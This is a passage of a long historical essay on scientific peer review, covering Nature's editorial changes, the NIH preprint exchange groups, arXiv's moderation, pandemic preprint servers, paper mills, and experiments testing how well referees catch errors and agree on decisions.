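John Maddox became editor of *Nature* in 1966 and found almost 2,000 manuscripts waiting. He held daily editorial meetings, tracked papers on index cards and sought work from leading laboratories, some of which he printed without review. As *Nature* became faster, more authors sent papers, and in 1971 he split it into three journals to make room. Authors in the two new ones felt demoted, and the journals lost money.

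David Davies replaced Maddox in 1973, returned *Nature* to a single journal and required outside refereeing. His staff still read submissions first. According to Physics World's *Nature's ups and downs*, referees received the papers that passed this reading, so refereeing was added to editorial selection. The journal accepted 35% of papers in 1974 and about 12.5% by the late 1980s.

Refereeing probably did more to protect *Nature*'s standing than to raise it. The journal was already rejecting most submissions, and referees made those rejections look less arbitrary. American universities were also beginning to expect peer-reviewed papers from candidates for tenure, a permanent academic post, which gave those candidates less reason to choose a journal whose editor decided alone.

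Davies made this change two years before the NSF hearings, and *Science* made it about twenty years before them, so the hearings cannot explain why these journals adopted refereeing. The *British Journal of Anaesthesia* also adopted refereeing early and gradually. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research* (2023), a history of that journal, shows that editors asked senior anaesthetists for opinions from at least the 1950s, and that the journal's board approved a list of outside assessors in July 1972.

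Burnham goes further and denies that journal refereeing grew out of grant review or interacted with it. Baldwin agrees that the two developed largely separately, but she believes they came together in the 1970s, when scientists had to justify their control over public money. She makes this case at book length in *In Referees We Trust?* (MIT Press, November 2026). In her account, scientists told legislators that awarding grants without review by the applicants' peers would violate a core principle of science, and this argument succeeded so well that people applied it to all of science.

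Workload and specialisation better explain when editors began to use referees, while Baldwin's political explanation better accounts for why refereeing became a condition of respectability, and why this happened first in the United States. Her argument is weakest where it moves from grants to journals. The new name did spread from one to the other, and the *Lancet* editors' worries show that American expectations put pressure on editors, but tenure committees could have created much of that pressure without Congress.

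### The Information Exchange Groups

Editors had begun to defend refereeing against a different challenge in the 1960s, when American officials started mailing unrefereed papers to biologists. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes how Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old administrator at the NIH, devised the scheme in January 1961 with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. It was organized into Information Exchange Groups, each covering one narrow field. Members could send the NIH a paper, a comment or anything else, and the NIH copied and mailed it to everyone in the group for free. Anyone above graduate student could apply, though the group's chairman decided whom to admit. Members were not supposed to cite these "memos" without permission, but they agreed to accept them as evidence of priority.

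Albritton invited Francis Crick to join, but Crick replied that there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his field. Other scientists were keener, and the first group, on how cells produce energy, grew from 32 members to 386 in four years. By the end of 1965 the scheme had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 different memos. When a seventh group, on nucleic acids and the genetic code, opened in early 1966, more than 1,100 scientists joined at once. Crick had changed his mind by then, and he circulated his "wobble hypothesis", about how cells read the genetic code, as a memo.

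About four-fifths of the memos were articles. Journals had already accepted around a third of these, and the rest had not yet been through peer review.

The scheme became expensive because every memo went to every member. Each copy cost between 10 and 50 cents, so sending a single memo cost roughly $39 to $193 for a group of 386 and $110 to $550 for a group of 1,100. Larger groups also wrote more memos. If members kept writing at the same rate, a group that doubled in size produced twice as many memos for twice as many people, so the NIH had to make four times as many copies. Officials expected to spend $400,000 in 1967.

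In surveys, 94% of the members who answered said that a memo had helped them with a research decision, and 68% thought the memos saved time and money. These members had, however, chosen to join. Cobb finds no evidence that the memos led to more debate, one of Albritton's main aims.

### The editors' ban

The American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, acted first. At a meeting in April 1966, its members objected that the memos were "complete publications" and might "ultimately supersede" immunology journals. They voted 56 to 39 against publishing articles that the immunology group had already circulated.

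That summer *Nature*'s editorial writers attacked preprints for "inaccessibility, impermanence, illiteracy, uneven quality, and lack of considered judgment". They also suggested that the NIH spend some of the money to make journals more efficient. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, thought people might see the memos as "government-subsidised shoddy merchandise", and suspected that some scientists wanted to escape a discipline that kept science honest.

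In September 1966 editors representing 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to reject any article that had circulated as a memo. Most of the editors had not consulted their societies or editorial boards. Biologists needed journal publications, so few would risk sending the NIH a preprint after that. In November the NIH announced that it would close the groups the following March, partly because of the editors' decision and partly because its costs were rising. Only the group working on interferon, a protein that cells make against viruses, continued, lasting until at least the late 1970s. Its 250 members kept costs down with eight-page memos in reduced type.

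Green thought the editors used arguments about quality, copyright and duplication to hide their fear that their journals would lose prestige if another organization delivered the same papers six months to a year earlier.

The terms of the ban support him. Editors who worried about quality could have sent circulated papers to referees and rejected the bad ones, but the Vienna editors refused all circulated papers, even those that a journal had already accepted. *Nature* had especially weak grounds to complain about a lack of considered judgement, since it would not require outside refereeing for another seven years. In February 1967, after the groups had been defeated, its editorial writer promised publication within a few weeks, to "beat the IEG at their own game".

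### The Ingelfinger rule

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that he would reject any manuscript that had already appeared elsewhere. He applied the rule not only to papers in other journals but also to preprints and to findings that authors had given to the press, and his successors later extended it to websites. *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (Altman, 1996) found that many other medical journals had adopted the rule. An author who described a result to a reporter too early could lose the chance to publish it in any of these journals.

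Arnold Relman, Ingelfinger's successor, defended the rule in *More on the Ingelfinger rule* (1988), saying that it mainly served the journal's readers, who were doctors and medical researchers, but also benefited the public. Supporters argued that results released before peer review might be wrong. This argument is stronger in medicine than in most of biology, because a doctor or patient may act on a mistaken report immediately. Critics replied that the rule held back useful information, and a correct result can also matter to a patient waiting for treatment.

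The rule also helped the journal attract subscribers and reporters, who would have had less reason to come to it for findings already in circulation. Ingelfinger and Relman could benefit from this even if they sincerely wanted to protect patients. The immunologists had been more candid when they worried that memos would replace their journals.

Physics editors were just as hostile to organised preprints. In the mid-1960s Samuel Goudsmit of *Physical Review Letters* opposed a central register because it would give an unrefereed paper "virtually the same status as a formal publication". But physicists found a cheaper way to share their work than copying every paper for every member. In January 1969 the library of Stanford's particle accelerator laboratory began mailing a regular list of new preprints, which had about 1,600 subscribers within a year.

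## Preprint servers, open access and paper mills, 1991–2022

Around 1990, physicists' access to new research still depended on whom they knew. Authors mailed photocopies of their preprints to a short list of colleagues, and people at less famous institutions had to hope someone on the list would share. Joanne Cohn, a young physicist in Princeton, collected papers and emailed them to a list that grew to more than a hundred readers. Paul Ginsparg was at the Los Alamos National Laboratory when he got the idea for arXiv. In *It was twenty years ago today*, Ginsparg (2011) recalls that the idea came from a remark at a meeting in June 1991, when a physicist worried that emailed papers would fill his disk allowance while he was travelling.

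Authors emailed their papers to one computer, which stored each under a number. Subscribers received a daily list of new titles and abstracts, and the computer sent the full text only on request. Ginsparg wrote the software in a few afternoons, and the first paper arrived on 14 August 1991. He expected about 100 papers a year and received 400 in the first six months. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, when the printed copies would be available. He kept them all after a colleague told him that the archive was easier to search than his own office.

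arXiv sent papers only on request, which also avoided the cost of mailing every paper to every member. That cost had helped close the biologists' Information Exchange Groups in the 1960s. By 1994 arXiv could store an average paper for 4 cents, however many people read it.

### Why physicists accepted papers without referees

Particle theorists were already relying on unrefereed papers. Ginsparg (1994), in *first steps toward electronic research communication*, says they had shared their research by post since the mid-1970s, with larger groups spending $15,000 to $20,000 a year on copying, postage and labour. Journals took six months to a year to print a paper, and by then the people who needed it had read it. They preferred to check results themselves rather than trust "overworked or otherwise careless referees". Theorists can often do this by redoing a calculation at a desk, without the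 months of laboratory work that biologists may need to repeat an experiment.

arXiv also benefited from starting before journals went online in the mid to late 1990s, which gave it what the biologist Jessica Polka called a "digital monopoly" in Undark's *Why Preprints in Physics, But Not Biology?* (2016). Physicists accepted the date on an arXiv paper as proof of priority, so an author who posted first did not risk losing credit because of a slow referee.

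In the 1960s an editor at the American Physical Society opposed a central register of preprints, but in the late 1990s the society endorsed arXiv because its members already used it. Ginsparg (2017), in *Preprint Déjà Vu*, explains that journals "cannot risk alienating their authors". In 1966, biochemistry editors had been able to ban already circulated papers from their journals because authors depended more on the journals than the journals did on any one author.

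Journals continued to certify research. Ginsparg checked the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014 and found that journals had published more than 80% of them. Most of the others were theses, lecture notes and conference papers not intended for journals.

### arXiv's filters

Ginsparg warned in 1994 that "crackpots" with perpetual-motion machines might swamp the archive as the internet spread beyond universities. The archive had been adding moderators since 1992, starting with algebraic geometry. Whoever proposed a new subject area usually became its moderator. Moderators ask whether a competent journal editor would at least send the paper to referees. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who finds a paper acceptable does nothing, and arXiv posts it.

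Reyes-Galindo interviewed five physics moderators for *Automating the Horae* (2016). They looked for familiar names, current topics and appropriate references, and seldom read a whole paper. Ginsparg calls this "the one-look approximation to peer review". One moderator thought he had rejected between three and five papers in ten years. Another had sometimes spent two or three hours on a doubtful case.

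Software does some of the sorting before a moderator sees a paper. One program, a naive Bayes classifier, works out a paper's subject from its technical words. If "superconductivity" appears in one in five condensed-matter papers but only one in 500 astrophysics papers, and the two subjects are equally common, a new paper containing the word is 100 times as likely to come from condensed matter as from astrophysics. The program multiplies such ratios for all the technical words and chooses the subject with the highest result.

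Ginsparg built the classifier to save moderators' time, but noticed that the papers it could not classify were often by amateurs. A second program compares how often authors use very common words, such as "the" and "of", because trained physicists use them in characteristic proportions. Both programs favour people who write like physicists, but neither tests the physics. Because arXiv updates the programs partly from moderators' decisions, any bias in those decisions could carry over into the software.

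Since 17 January 2004, new submitters have also needed an endorsement for each subject area. Most people at recognised institutions get one automatically. Others need one from an established author who posted enough papers in the area between three months and five years ago. Ginsparg had sketched a stricter scheme ten years earlier, in which trusted users would admit newcomers and be responsible for them. Those who abused the system could lose their permission, as could whoever had admitted them.

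With endorsement, arXiv revived the Royal Society's custom of vouching but required less of the person who vouched. The Society printed a communicator's name with each paper he vouched for. An arXiv endorser vouches once for a person, in confidence, and does not have to read a paper closely or know whether it is correct. Endorsers therefore risk less of their reputation than communicators did, though arXiv can stop them from endorsing. Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, told Scientific American that "we're sort of limping along with it because it's better than nothing".

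Moderators can also move a paper to another subject area. Papers that interest no specialist group go into general physics or general mathematics. Officially these are ordinary categories, but Reyes-Galindo found physicists online calling general physics a "trash bin". Ginsparg modelled general physics on the sessions where the American Physical Society let any member speak, however eccentric the talk.

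Outright rejection is less common. Moderators rejected just under 1% of physics submissions between July 2014 and June 2015. By early 2022, arXiv was holding about 6% of submissions across all subjects for further checks and rejecting about 2%. About 200 volunteers shared the work. On the busiest days, arXiv received 1,200 submissions, an average of six per volunteer, though some handled up to 30.

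arXiv almost never removes a paper after posting it. An author or administrator can replace the current version with a withdrawal notice, but readers can normally still open the earlier versions. Ginsparg put retractions and corrections forced by moderators at less than 0.1% of submissions.

### Excluded authors and viXra

In July 2009 Philip Gibbs, an independent British physicist, founded viXra (arXiv spelled backwards), which accepted papers without restriction. He had read complaints that arXiv's staff unfairly rejected papers or moved them to general physics. Gibbs told Physics World (2009) that he wanted to see "what kind of stuff is not managing to get into the arXiv". EASE (2009), the European Association of Science Editors, reported that the site also described itself as a parody and promised to take papers "regardless of quality, quantity, or sanity".

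Some of the complaints came from scientists with good credentials. Marni Sheppeard, a theorist at Oxford, believed one speculative preprint had put her on a blacklist. Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate, made a similar accusation. Ginsparg denied any blacklist existed. He said the filters were biased only towards "the interests of people within the research community", and that many of those people thought arXiv already had too much "garbage". But he acknowledged to Reyes-Galindo that the system flagged papers on topics that had "gone past their sell-by date".

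Kelk and Devine (2012) compared papers from the two archives. All the arXiv authors they examined belonged to a university or similar institution, compared with 35% of viXra's. The viXra papers were also shorter, averaging 9.9 pages against 14.3. This confirms that the archives had different authors. But nobody has checked how many of viXra's papers were sound, so we can't use Gibbs's experiment to estimate how much good work arXiv was missing.

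The best-documented complaint came from Nicolas Gisin, a prominent quantum physicist in Geneva, in *Thought police* (2015). In 2014 two of his doctoral students wrote a paper arguing that nothing can fall into a black hole, because the hole would evaporate first. Gisin thought they were probably wrong, but neither he nor the colleagues he asked could find a mistake. arXiv held the paper for months and then rejected it as "inappropriate". *Physics Letters A* published it the next year, after two referees had reported and the students had added a calculation. Meanwhile, arXiv had immediately rejected the students' second paper, which only simplified the proof of an accepted result.

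Gisin objected that the moderators gave no reason for their decision. He could not show that they were wrong about the physics, and he did not try to. In 2017 an arXiv representative told another author, Deepak Vaid, that "moderators are not referees and do not provide details with their decisions". Sigurdsson explained that "we don't want to get into an argument". arXiv had so few volunteers that it could hardly have written to everyone it refused, but authors who are refused without explanation cannot answer a mistaken objection.

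Being refused by arXiv also mattered more as the server grew. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013), a protest by an unorthodox cosmologist, calls arXiv a monopoly and says physicists hardly notice papers posted elsewhere. In disputed cases, arXiv sometimes told authors to publish in a journal first, which made arXiv harder to get into than the journal. In 2025, it applied the same condition to all review articles and position papers in computer science, according to The Decoder.

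### bioRxiv, medRxiv and the pandemic

Biologists took much longer to adopt preprints. In 1999 Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health, proposed a public archive with a preprint section. The archive opened without one, and many biologists still credited a discovery to whoever published it first in a journal. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory launched bioRxiv for biology in November 2013. In June 2019 the laboratory, Yale University and the publisher BMJ launched medRxiv for health research.

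Staff at bioRxiv removed anything that was not science, as well as what co-founder Richard Sever called "obvious spam and clear garbage". Checks at medRxiv were stricter because patients might act on what they read there. Authors had to declare ethical approval, funding and competing interests, and screeners considered whether a mistaken paper could endanger public health. Sever's co-founder, John Inglis, says in TBR News Media's *CSHL’s pre-print servers share scientific information quickly and responsibly* that he is glad they gave health research its own server.

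COVID-19 tested both servers within months. Before the pandemic, medRxiv held 788 preprints. By 12 May 2020 it had 2,618 on the coronavirus alone, and bioRxiv had 633, according to Caixin Global's *Preprint platforms tighten rules to deter bad coronavirus research* (2020). Early on, bioRxiv posted a paper that suggested a suspicious likeness between the new virus and HIV. The authors soon withdrew it, and bioRxiv put a banner on its site. The banner, quoted in Science Chronicle (2025), warned that its papers "should not guide health-related behaviour" and that journalists should not present them as settled.

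The screeners also changed their rules. bioRxiv began to refuse papers that predicted treatments from computer models alone. The medRxiv team considered refusing extreme forecasts of how fast the virus would spread, to avoid causing panic, but the idea soon looked naive as real cases surged. Their decisions sometimes differed from those of other servers. A health-policy laboratory in San Francisco submitted 16 papers to three preprint servers and had six rejected or removed, all on COVID-19. Another server accepted three of the six.

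By March 2021 medRxiv had withdrawn 18 preprints, 13 of them about the pandemic, according to the COVID-19 Critical Intelligence Unit (2021), an Australian government advisory group. The unit gives the share as 0.002%, but that would imply 900,000 preprints, so it was probably 0.2%. The low withdrawal rate does not prove that the rest were sound, since authors can leave a bad paper up. The unit also reports that 63 of 139 studies with more than one source or version changed in at least one part of the evidence. Readers who relied on the first version may have missed something important.

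Refereed journals made serious mistakes under the same pressure. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each published a COVID-19 paper based on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere. The referees had read the papers without seeing the records. Both journals retracted their papers that June because independent reviewers could not obtain the records to check the data.

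### PLOS ONE and author-paid publishing

Varmus and two biologists then founded the Public Library of Science, or PLOS, a publisher whose articles anyone could read for free. In December 2006 it launched *PLOS ONE*, a journal that told referees to judge only whether a study was technically sound and to leave its importance for readers to decide after publication. The founders thought importance was largely a matter of taste, and that authors wasted referees' time by submitting sound papers to one journal after another until an editor found them interesting enough.

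*PLOS ONE* had referees check a paper's facts, as far as they could from the paper alone, but not judge its importance. This was nearly the opposite of the policy in the Royal Society's 1752 notice, under which a committee chose papers for the importance or novelty of their subjects and left authors responsible for the facts. Researchers liked *PLOS ONE*'s approach, and by 2013 the journal was publishing more than 30,000 papers a year.

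To make articles free to read, *PLOS ONE* charged authors a fee for each paper it accepted. This changed the economics of selection. In the 1890s every extra page had cost the Royal Society money, so its treasurer wanted fewer and shorter papers. A publisher that charges per accepted paper earns more from each one:

fee income = submissions × share accepted × fee

A hypothetical journal that receives 1,000 papers and charges $2,000 for each one it publishes earns $600,000 if it accepts 30% and $1.2 million if it accepts 60%. Its unpaid referees write the same number of reports either way. Publishers still have a reason to be selective, because authors will avoid a journal with a bad reputation, but the extra income comes at once, while a reputation can take years to decline.

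MDPI, a large author-paid publisher based in Switzerland, grew from 36,000 papers in 2017 to 167,000 in 2020, according to an analysis by the economist Paolo Crosetto cited in *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024). Much of the increase came from special issues, collections on a single theme for which a guest editor gathers papers. Between 2016 and 2020 the number of special-issue papers rose 7.5-fold, while the time from submission to publication halved. Crosetto thought the speed was good for authors but expected the special issues to make MDPI more predatory. MDPI editors had three times rejected work by the critics who cite him, which gave those critics a grievance but also shows that the company did turn papers away.

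Wittich (2018), in *My experiences as a Specialty Chief Editor of Frontiers in Microbiology*, more directly accuses another author-paid publisher, Frontiers, of reversing her decisions and dismissing her for rejecting too many papers. As a referee for society journals, she had recommended rejecting about 80% of papers, and nobody had complained. This is only her side of the dispute, and one dismissal cannot establish a company's general policy.

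*The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), by Hanson, Gomez Barreiro and colleagues, reported that two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, indexed about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists had grown little if at all. That is growth of 6.6% a year, enough to double output in under 11 years. If reports per paper and the number of referees stayed the same, a referee who wrote five reports in 2016 would have needed to write more than seven in 2022. The databases list only published papers, so reviewing rejected ones would add to this workload.

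### How paper mills work

Some of the new papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or formulaic papers to people who need publications. ZME Science's *A massive fraud ring is publishing thousands of fake studies* explains that customers often buy a place in the author list of a paper someone else has already written, then use it to win a job or promotion. Brokers find the customers, and some arrange for a co-operative editor to accept the paper. Special issues were useful to mills because a guest editor they had placed could get dozens of papers past a journal's regular staff.

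Volunteers discovered many of the mills by noticing odd wording. Some writers copied a published paper and ran it through software that replaced words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers would find no match. The software also replaced technical terms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". *Tortured phrases* (2021) named these substitutions and used them to search for suspect papers. No specialist would write such phrases, and a referee who had read the paper should have objected.

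The same investigators examined dates in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They found 111 overlapping groups of at least ten papers with identical dates for submission, revision and acceptance. They acknowledged that overworked editors might be the cause, but it seems unlikely that referees judged so many different papers in exactly the same time. Other investigators looked for cases where several papers used the same image to show the results of supposedly different experiments.

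In an August 2025 study, Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues found that 0.25% of the editors at *PLOS ONE* had handled over 30% of its retracted papers. *How Organized Fraud Is Eroding the Foundations of Science*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that some of these editors had repeatedly accepted one another's submissions. The researchers could trace this because *PLOS ONE* prints the responsible editor's name on each paper. Journals that keep editors anonymous may have the same problem, but outsiders can't see it.

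### Hindawi and the growth of fraud

Hindawi, an author-paid publisher that relied heavily on special issues, had the largest known infiltration. The American publisher Wiley bought it in 2021 for $298 million. Investigators then found that fraudsters had served as guest editors and referees for its special issues. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 alone, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. Wiley closed several of the worst-affected journals and dropped the Hindawi name.

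Richardson and Amaral's group also used retraction records, editorial records and duplicated images to estimate how fast the fraud was growing. The number of suspected mill papers appearing each year was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers was doubling every 15 years, according to The New York Times (2025). Retractions were doubling every 3.5 years, according to ZME Science. The other columns below are calculated from these figures.

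| Papers per year | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% | 16-fold |
| Retractions | 3.5 years | 22% | 3.3-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 4.7% | 1.3-fold |

The growth rates do not mean that fakes outnumber genuine papers. Some of the apparent growth could also come from more people looking for fakes. But the researchers think the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number they have identified. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025), one co-author compared fighting the mills to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon". Even if the count of suspected papers is inflated, publishers are falling behind unless the true number is growing by less than 22% a year.

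### Keeping a record that can change

Librarians could not easily warn readers that a paper in a bound volume was false. Online, a publisher can attach the warning to the paper itself. A retracted paper stays in the archive, so readers can still see its claims, but it carries a public notice that nobody should rely on it.

Readers need to be able to find the same paper years later, so both arXiv and journals give each paper a persistent identifier, a code that stays the same even if the web address changes. Early arXiv authors could replace a paper under its old number, which let them add a result and keep the original date. arXiv therefore began to keep every version, each with its own date, and labelled them v1, v2 and so on. Anyone settling a dispute over who was first can check what an author had shown by a given date.

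Stable numbers also made unrefereed papers easy to cite. *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing* points out that the most cited high-energy physics article of 1998 spent about ten months as an unpublished preprint.

Retraction notices have been less effective than the technology allows, partly because readers keep downloaded copies and take references from other papers without opening the cited paper. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction.

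## What experiments show that referees can and cannot do, 1982–2026

Editors made refereeing standard before anyone had tested it much. Boudreau's survey *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, revised in January 2026, found only 52 published experiments run inside working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies.

Editors ask referees to catch errors, catch fraud, judge how important a paper is, and help the author improve it. A referee may do one of these tasks well and another badly, so a result about one task can't show whether refereeing works in general.

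### Twelve papers sent back to their journals

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published the most famous of these tests. They took 12 papers that 12 psychology journals had printed 18 to 32 months earlier, each with at least one author from a leading department. They replaced the authors with invented people at obscure places such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" and sent each paper back to the journal that had published it. Three journals spotted the duplicate. Of the 18 referees who read the other nine papers, 16 recommended rejection, and the journals rejected eight of the nine.

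Referees seemed to have accepted the originals because of the names on them, but Boudreau doubts that the experiment can show this. An unknown author at a minor university would have been a fairer comparison than one at an institute that sounded made up. Psychology had also changed since the originals were published, and some referees may have recognised a paper and recommended rejection without saying why. Peters and Ceci had also planned to submit rejected papers under eminent names, but they had to stop when editors found out.

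Nine papers is also a very small sample. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If each paper had an 80% chance of rejection whatever its history, at least eight of the nine would fail 44% of the time:

0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 = 0.44

So bias towards famous authors is not needed to explain the result. But without such bias, a paper's first acceptance would have been no help in predicting a second, which is hardly reassuring.

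### Planted errors

Other researchers put errors into a manuscript and counted how many each referee mentioned. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* invented a trial of a migraine drug, with faults that included tossing a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment. The same year Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, added eight errors to a paper the journal had already accepted. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major errors and five minor ones to each of three published papers.

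| Trial | Referees | Errors planted | Average share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 32% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 21% to 26% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | about 600 | 9 major | 29% |

Godlee's group also hid the authors' names from some referees and asked some to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of errors the referees found.

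Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help referees. They gave one group a day-long workshop, sent another a package for self-study, and left a third untrained. On the next paper, two to three months later, the self-study group found 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after that, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Another later review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials with 616 referees and found no improvement in their reports.

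These trials probably underestimate what referees notice, because the researchers counted only the errors that referees wrote down, and a referee who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that referees who did not recommend rejection caught fewer errors, even though they had more reason to keep looking. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned that the trial had assigned its patients in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. Referees do no better with ordinary mistakes. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

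Referees can miss most errors and still reject most bad papers. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 referees recommended accepting his invented trial. Suppose that a referee has a 30% chance of noticing any given error, independently of the rest:

- chance of finding at least one of nine errors: 1 − 0.7⁹ = 96%
- chance that three referees all miss a single error: 0.7³ = 34%

Referees will almost certainly become suspicious of a paper full of mistakes, but if a paper has a single fatal mistake, three referees will all miss it about a third of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some errors are hard for any referee to spot.

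Extra referees do raise new points, though. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the published reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, a second human referee repeated only about a quarter of the first referee's points. Editors can therefore catch more errors by asking more people, but each additional report adds to the load on a limited number of referees.

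### Fraud

Referees can find planted errors by reading a paper, but reading may not reveal invented data. Boudreau points out that referees judge whether a paper is plausible and rigorous, and do not repeat the study or reanalyse the data to verify its results. *Science* published two fraudulent stem-cell papers by the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk after peer review. The referees of the Surgisphere papers never saw the hospital records the company said it had.

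Known frauds don't show how often referees catch fabrication, because nobody counts the fabricated papers they stop. The closest thing to a large test came in 2013, when the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of an invented paper about a cancer drug made from lichen to 304 open-access journals. At least 157 accepted it. But Bohannon had filled the paper with elementary flaws, so the test mainly showed which journals barely checked submissions. He also left out subscription journals, which might have done no better.

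There is little reason to expect referees to catch a careful fabricator. Volunteers exposed paper mills by comparing many papers, but a referee usually sees only one manuscript.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether a second committee would make the same decisions about its submissions. Conference papers count in machine learning much as journal articles do elsewhere. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge them. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment without telling the referees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the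 second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreements, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows describe the same decisions. In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 papers, but 101 of those were rejections. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of them. When a conference rejects most submissions, two committees can agree about most papers and still produce very different programmes:

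share of accepted papers that would change = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

For 2021, the share of the programme that would have changed with a different committee is 23.0% ÷ (2 × 22.7%), or about 51%. Random selection at the same acceptance rate would have changed about 77%, so the real committees did clearly better than chance. The 2014 estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true share between 38% and 62%. The 2021 sample was five times as large and produced nearly the same estimate.

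Between the two experiments, submissions rose from 1,678 to 9,122, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become less consistent. The number of referees grew almost as fast, from about 1,500 to more than 8,000, so each referee's load may not have risen much.

### Why the committees disagreed

Cortes and Lawrence divided each referee's score into three parts:

score = quality that all referees see + this referee's general harshness or generosity + this referee's own opinion of this paper

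After correcting for how harsh each referee was overall, they found that shared judgement and personal opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of the variation in scores. They then simulated a conference with three such referees per paper, none of them careless. When they reran the simulation, about 37% of the accepted papers were different.

In 2021 the organisers asked the people in charge of the split decisions why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of replies, they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements were about facts, such as when only one committee noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

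The committees would have disagreed more if they had been more selective. One recommended 29 papers for the more prestigious talks and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three. In a 2018 grant experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which eventually won funding, though some only after revision. Boudreau reports that agreement between reviewers of the same proposal was close to zero.

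Referees can be consistent without being right, since two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, referees' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the referees had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

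Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are so similar. But Boudreau similarly concludes from the wider set of experiments that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

Presentation may also influence the ranking. Among accepted NeurIPS papers, the best predictor of citations was referees' confidence in their own reports, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing raised that confidence. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language edit, but caution that editing can also make a paper's real contribution easier to see.

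### Do papers get better?

Comparing a preprint with its published version cannot show exactly what referees added. Many COVID-19 studies changed between versions, but a change is not always an improvement, and authors also revise in response to new data or comments from readers. The comparison also leaves out papers that no journal accepted.

In two trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, researchers randomly assigned papers to ordinary review or to review with an additional statistical referee. Assessors scored the submitted and revised versions on 36 points of reporting. The earlier trial, by Arnau and colleagues (2003), had only 43 papers and found no clear difference. Cobo and colleagues (2007) analysed 115 papers and found that scores rose by 4.5 points after ordinary review and by 9.1 with a statistical referee. Giving referees a checklist instead made almost no difference.

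The average paper had started at 84.5, so these gains were modest. Every paper in the trial had referees, so the 4.5 points could include improvements that authors would have made without them. The extra gain from a statistical referee is more certain because papers were randomly assigned one, though it could have come from having another reader rather than from that reader's knowledge of statistics. The assessors scored how fully authors had reported their work, and a fully reported study can still reach the wrong conclusion.

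Authors also receive unhelpful comments. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists judged each criticism separately. Even for the best-rated human referee on each paper, they considered only 48% of the criticisms correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

### Separate scores for quality and impact

If referees agree more about whether a study is sound than about whether it matters, editors could ask the two questions separately. Editors at *PLOS ONE* had asked only about soundness. McGargill, Liu and colleagues had referees score both in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (*PLOS Biology*, September 2026).

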